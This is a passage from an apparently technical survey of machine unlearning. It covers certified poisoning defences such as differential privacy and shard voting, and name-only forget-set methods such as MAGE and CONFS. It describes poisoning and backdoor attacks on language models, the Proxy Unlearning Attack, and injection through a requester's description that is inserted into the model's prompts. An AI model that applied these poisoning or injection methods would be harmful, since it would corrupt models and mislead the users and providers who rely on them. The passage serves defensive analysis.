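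If poison has already made a backdoor likely, the attacker may need little help from the deletions. Differential privacy also limits the effect of the poison. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) considers an attacker who can change at most $k$ records and wants to minimise a score that measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. If the score is never negative, group privacy implies that the attacker cannot reduce its expected value below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times the original. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten changed records, that limit is about 37% of the original.

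Providers who train neural networks this way usually have to accept a weaker guarantee. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can influence a training step and adds random noise. The original inequality then holds only up to a small extra probability $\delta$, which after $k$ deletions grows to

$$\delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the extra term is about 0.00016 for ten deletions, which may be acceptable. For 100 deletions it exceeds 2, so the guarantee no longer limits anything.

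The noise also makes the model less accurate, and a value as strict as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires a lot of noise. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that differentially private training often reduces performance excessively and can introduce discriminatory effects.

### A limit from voting

A provider that trains a separate model on each of several fixed shards can also limit the effect of deletions by letting the models vote. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 for an answer. Deletions that touch nine shards can change at most nine votes, which leaves a majority of 26 to 24. Deletions that touch ten shards can force a tie at 25 to 25. In general, if the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, deletions that touch $m$ shards cannot change the result as long as

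$$2m < n_1 - n_2$$

It makes no difference whether the nine shards lose one record each or thousands. But deleting ten records, each from a different shard, could produce a tie if every deletion changed the vote of that shard's model. If the provider put all of a contributor's records in the same shard, the attacker would need ten accounts to do this.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) proposed this kind of voting as a defence against poisoning. A hash of each record determines its shard, so deleting one record never moves another to a different shard. The guarantee protected at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions of training images on MNIST, and against 20 on another dataset. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by cutting the data into smaller pieces and giving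 each piece to several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much room for further improvement.

The guarantee can also cover inputs with a trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The provider cannot calculate the margin in advance for a trigger it doesn't know, but it can check the vote each time a user asks a question. Suppose deletions have touched 12 shards since the last tested release, and the current vote is 30 to 20. Those 12 models could have decided the result, so the provider can flag the answer as unreliable.

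The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of 50 models learns from only 2% of the data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, even three shards lowered accuracy from about 87% to 83.2%, and nine shards lowered it by more than twice as much. Fewer shards reduce accuracy less but give little protection. With two shards, changing one vote is enough to force a tie, so the successful attacks on two-shard systems do not contradict the guarantee.

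Sharding also gives attackers a way to interrupt the service. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that a model has to go offline while the provider retrains it, so an attacker can take the whole ensemble offline by submitting many requests at once. With 50 shards, it takes an average of about 225 randomly placed deletions to touch them all.

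The method of Sosnin and colleagues needs no ensemble. It follows training step by step and calculates the range of values each parameter could have taken if up to $n$ records had been missing. If every model within these ranges gives the same answer to a question, removing up to $n$ records and retraining cannot change that answer. The provider could then keep answering such questions while deletion requests wait.

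The calculation is fast, but its guarantees are weaker than those from voting. Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with voting on MNIST, against attacks that change labels, which are harder to limit than deletions. Voting gave the stronger guarantee in every case, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while their method took a few seconds. The guarantees from their method also tend to weaken as networks grow, and they fail for inputs close to the decision boundary.

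### Why the limits do not cover gradient ascent

Both the differential-privacy limit and the voting limit assume that the provider deletes real training records and retrains on the rest. A provider that runs gradient ascent on submitted records instead changes the existing parameters directly, which may produce a model that the training algorithm would almost never produce from any similar dataset. The differential-privacy inequality does not apply to such a model. Voting does not help either if the provider runs the ascent on all 50 models, because one altered record can then change all 50 votes.

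This matters most for large language models, because retraining one after every request is prohibitively expensive and training 50 of them on separate data would be even less practical. Providers can still test a copy of the updated model before release and link requests over time, but neither step guarantees protection against damage they did not test for.

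## Requests that name a subject instead of supplying texts

Many attacks on language models depend on the requester's wording, so a provider could stop accepting texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues propose this in *From Anchors to Supervision*. With their method, MAGE, the requester submits only a name, or a name and a short description identifying the subject. The provider then builds the forget set from what it extracts from the model about that subject.

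Requests that give only a name predate MAGE. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave only the name of a famous person and had the model write the texts to unlearn. They argued that submitting private texts again can leak them, and that one fact may come from many training documents, which are very hard to find. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from a name and collects from the model's answers up to 100 people, places and works that point to the named subject. MAGE adds a way to decide which recalled items to trust and how they are connected.

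### From a name to a forget set

The provider first asks the model several times to write a few short statements about the subject. It extracts the people, places, works and dates from each answer, and scores each item $v$ by how often it recurs:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{number of answers that mention } v}{\text{number of answers}}$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues used ten answers. If the subject is a novelist and seven answers mention her home town, three a prize and one a sister, the scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The cut-off was 0.2 for the famous people in RWKU and 0.3 for the fictitious authors in TOFU, so with either cut-off the provider keeps the town and the prize and drops the mention of a sister.

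The cut-off removes details that the model made up once, but it can also remove a detail it memorized. If the model mentions the sister in a tenth of its answers, she has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in ten answers. The provider would probably miss her at this stage, although a user who asked often enough would still learn about her.

The provider next asks how each remaining item relates to the subject, and the answers bring up further items. It repeats this up to two steps away from the subject on RWKU and three on TOFU. This produces a graph of linked memories, where the weight $w(u,v)$ of a link is $v$'s share of all item mentions in answers about $u$. If answers about the town mention a school six times, a river twice and nothing else, the town's links to the school and the river have weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

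To choose material for the forget set, the provider takes random walks through the graph, starting from the subject. The probability of stepping from $u$ to $v$ is proportional to

$$\frac{w(u,v)}{1 + n_v}$$

where $n_v$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$. If the walks have visited the school twice and the river never, both now come to 0.25 and are equally likely. Strong memories therefore come up more often without crowding out the weak ones. The provider discards paths whose average link weight is below 0.3.

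For each pair of neighbouring items on a path, the model writes a sentence that connects them to the subject, then turns it into a question and answer. In one example, the question is which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and the answer is Taylor Swift. The unlearning loss applies only to the answer, to limit damage to everything else. The paper's instructions contradict this example because they require the question to contain the subject's name. This could matter because a model that no longer answers "Taylor Swift" might still list her songs when someone asks about her.

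The provider also generates neighbour questions from paths that start at items closely linked to the subject but never pass through the subject. The answer to one of them is Ed Sheeran. The provider can train the model to keep these answers while it forgets the others.

Building the graph took an average of 88 rounds of questioning for a famous person and 14 for a TOFU author, or about 880 and 140 queries at ten answers per round. The provider has to repeat this for each model because different models contain different information about the same person.

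### How selectively the model forgets

On the RWKU benchmark, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared MAGE with three other sources of forget sets. The one they label "RWKU" consists of questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia passages, and ELUDe has a similar origin. DirectQA prompts the model for questions and answers about the subject and keeps those it can confirm.

The table shows results for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), averaged over only eight people. The forget score measures how much the model still reveals about them, including under prompts designed to extract this information, so lower is better. The neighbour score measures closely related knowledge that the model should keep, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

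| Unlearning method | Source of the forget set | Forget score | Neighbour score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| NPO | RWKU | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 |
| NPO | ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 |
| NPO | DirectQA | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.466 |
| NPO | MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |
| Ascent with retain term | RWKU | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.371 |
| Ascent with retain term | ELUDe | 0.504 | 0.581 | 0.282 |
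| Ascent with retain term | DirectQA | 0.609 | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| Ascent with retain term | MAGE | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |

With NPO, MAGE produced the most forgetting of the four, but the model also forgot much that it should have kept. The forget score fell by 51%, the neighbour score by 41% and the score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, by 59%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the scores measure different things, but the TriviaQA drop shows that the model forgot far more than one celebrity. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%, so a provider who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

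Unlike the NPO runs, the runs with a retain term used the neighbour questions. They caused less collateral damage, though still more than with the RWKU questions. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the neighbour questions with Wikipedia text, the neighbour score fell from 0.584 to 0.564, so the questions helped only a little. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, MAGE with the same unlearning method lowered the forget score only slightly, from 0.695 to 0.668.

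They conclude that MAGE performs close to methods that use outside sources. That conclusion is fair for forgetting on Llama 2, but less so for retaining what the model should have kept.

On TOFU, MAGE caused more forgetting and more damage to overall utility than DirectQA, but less of both than the original questions that had taught the model about the authors. When Llama 2 unlearned 1% of the authors with NPO, the share of the correct answers that it reproduced fell from 0.949 to 0.034 with the original questions, 0.249 with MAGE and 0.493 with DirectQA. The overall utility score fell from 0.628 to 0.295 with the original questions, 0.395 with MAGE and 0.574 with DirectQA.

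The result was worse than the overall score indicates for knowledge unrelated to the request. After gradient ascent, a combined score for knowledge of real authors fell from 0.167 to 0.005 with MAGE, but rose to 0.192 with the original questions. This may be because the model, when asked about an invented author, filled the gaps with real names and facts, which then entered the forget set.

### Recall as a guide to what the model knows

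In a comparison for one TOFU author, MAGE correctly recovered at least part of six of the eight profile entries, and DirectQA did so for two. MAGE missed his parents' occupations, which DirectQA found, and gave a wrong birth year alongside the right one. An honest requester could therefore be told that the deletion was complete while some personal details remained in the model.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether false memories matter. They had GPT-4 label the generated RWKU questions as correct or incorrect, then ran gradient ascent on mixtures in which 0% to 100% were correct. The results barely changed. The researchers suggest that matching the model's own patterns may matter more than accuracy. The result could also mean that gradient ascent on almost any question about a person suppresses answers about that person.

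Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, found that including facts the model never learned in an unlearning request can increase the damage to knowledge the request does not target. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn five of the ten. The probability of the correct answer fell from almost 1 to 0.31 for the targeted facts, 0.62 for the other five facts about the same authors, and 0.66 for facts about authors the request did not mention. Unlearning some facts about an author therefore had little specific effect on the rest. When the request also included five facts per author that the model had never seen, the probability for the unmentioned authors fell to 0.41.

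Letting people name a subject instead of supplying texts makes sense even when everyone is honest, because people cannot see what a model has memorised about them. Their own lists will omit some facts and include others that the model doesn't know. A malicious requester could add facts the model doesn't know on purpose, though Kim and colleagues did not test that. Requesters who submit only a name cannot do this, because they don't supply a list.

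Recall does not completely solve the problem. Kim and colleagues' own method, CONFS, also needs only a name. It breaks the model's statements into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and drops facts that the model contradicts when asked again. On TOFU, 54% of the facts in its forget sets were still absent from the data used to train the model on the authors. The share was 68% for a method modelled on RWKU and 91% when the model was simply prompted to list facts. Loss on retained data started at 0.45 and rose by 0.11 with CONFS, 0.31 with the RWKU-style method and 3.53 with simple listing. Loss rose more when more of the facts were absent from the training data, which suggests that unlearning invented facts causes collateral damage, although the three methods also differ in other ways.

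Better recall can reduce that damage. In a larger TOFU test with gradient ascent, CONFS lowered the probability of the answers to be forgotten from 0.99 to 0.37, close to the 0.30 reached with the original questions. The probability of retained answers fell from 0.99 to 0.62 with CONFS, compared with 0.33 with the original questions.

### What the requester no longer controls

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe their requests as easier to audit, but they base this claim on the design and did not test it. Every subject came from a benchmark, none of the requests was malicious, and no reviewer tried to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones.

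A requester who only names a subject cannot submit texts loaded with a common word such as "please", passages about other people, or altered records, because the provider writes the questions. A reviewer also has much less to read, and checking one name against an identity document is easier than checking hundreds of passages.

The short description remains a weakness. MAGE inserts the requester's text directly into its instructions to the model, both for recalling memories and for generating questions. A description could therefore steer the recall towards another subject or contain instructions of its own. A provider could avoid this by writing the descriptions itself and letting requesters choose from a list of subjects. That would work for celebrities, but most private individuals would not be on the list.

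### What the requester still controls

The requester still decides whom or what the model should forget. Anyone can submit a stranger's name, and no longer needs to know the training data or have texts about that person. The name alone is not evidence that the requester has the authority to ask, so the provider must check this separately.

Names are also ambiguous. A model may confuse people who share a common name, so one person's request could remove another's information. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Less is More* that unlearning one name can also change the model's behaviour on names that look similar, and they add such names to the material the model must retain. Their method places the requested name in ready-made sentences and trains the model's internal representations near the name to resemble those it has when it declines to answer. The method needs no recalled facts,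 but the requester still chooses the name.

A request that gives only a name also leaves unclear how much to remove. Someone who wants the model to forget an old address may not want it to forget everything else about them. A politician with a valid claim about one private detail might welcome the loss of everything else, including a record of misconduct. Requesters who want something narrower have to describe the information, which brings back some of the text that the design was meant to avoid.

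Even an authorised request to remove a correctly identified subject can do hidden harm. The Proxy Unlearning Attack damages one subject by removing others, and its requests contain only names. Li, Zhu and colleagues also define its forget set as the model's own knowledge of the named entities. MAGE's neighbour questions might not protect the target, because they cover things that appear alongside the requested subject in the model's output, and the target may never appear there. Nobody has tested the attack against MAGE, so the damage it would do is unknown.

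The argument against forget-set audits also applies to names, because the same name may overlap with a protected subject in one model but not in another.

### When the model recalls planted material

A forget set built from recall is only as reliable as the data that trained the model. Suppose someone publishes many web pages that falsely connect a scientist with a company, and the model learns the connection. The recurrence score would not filter it out, because the score separates stable memories from random errors, and a successful poisoning produces a stable memory. An error that appears in 2% of the model's answers has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least twice in ten answers. For a planted claim that appears in half of the model's answers, the chance is 99%.

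If the scientist later asks to be forgotten, the company enters the graph and the provider generates questions from it. The unlearning might then remove the false connection, which would be good. But the neighbour questions could include other planted claims about the company, and the provider would train the model to keep those answers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's recall of a fact does not show which document the fact came from. They include false answers that the model gives consistently, since it would otherwise keep giving them to users. That makes sense for privacy, because false claims can harm the people they describe, but it does not help a provider distinguish planted material from genuine material. Membership inference is unlikely to help either, because it performed near chance on large language models' training data in earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite.

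A backdoor is even harder to notice by questioning the model, because the provider's questions don't contain the trigger. If an attacker camouflaged a backdoor with material about some subject, a request naming that subject might remove only the camouflage. Researchers have shown this pattern with image classifiers, but apparently not with name-only requests to language models.

The provider can at least compare the generated questions with independent sources before using them. For a well-known person, this could expose planted claims, but it would require some of the reviewing that a name-only request was supposed to save. For a private person, the provider may have nothing to compare them with except what the requester is willing to disclose.
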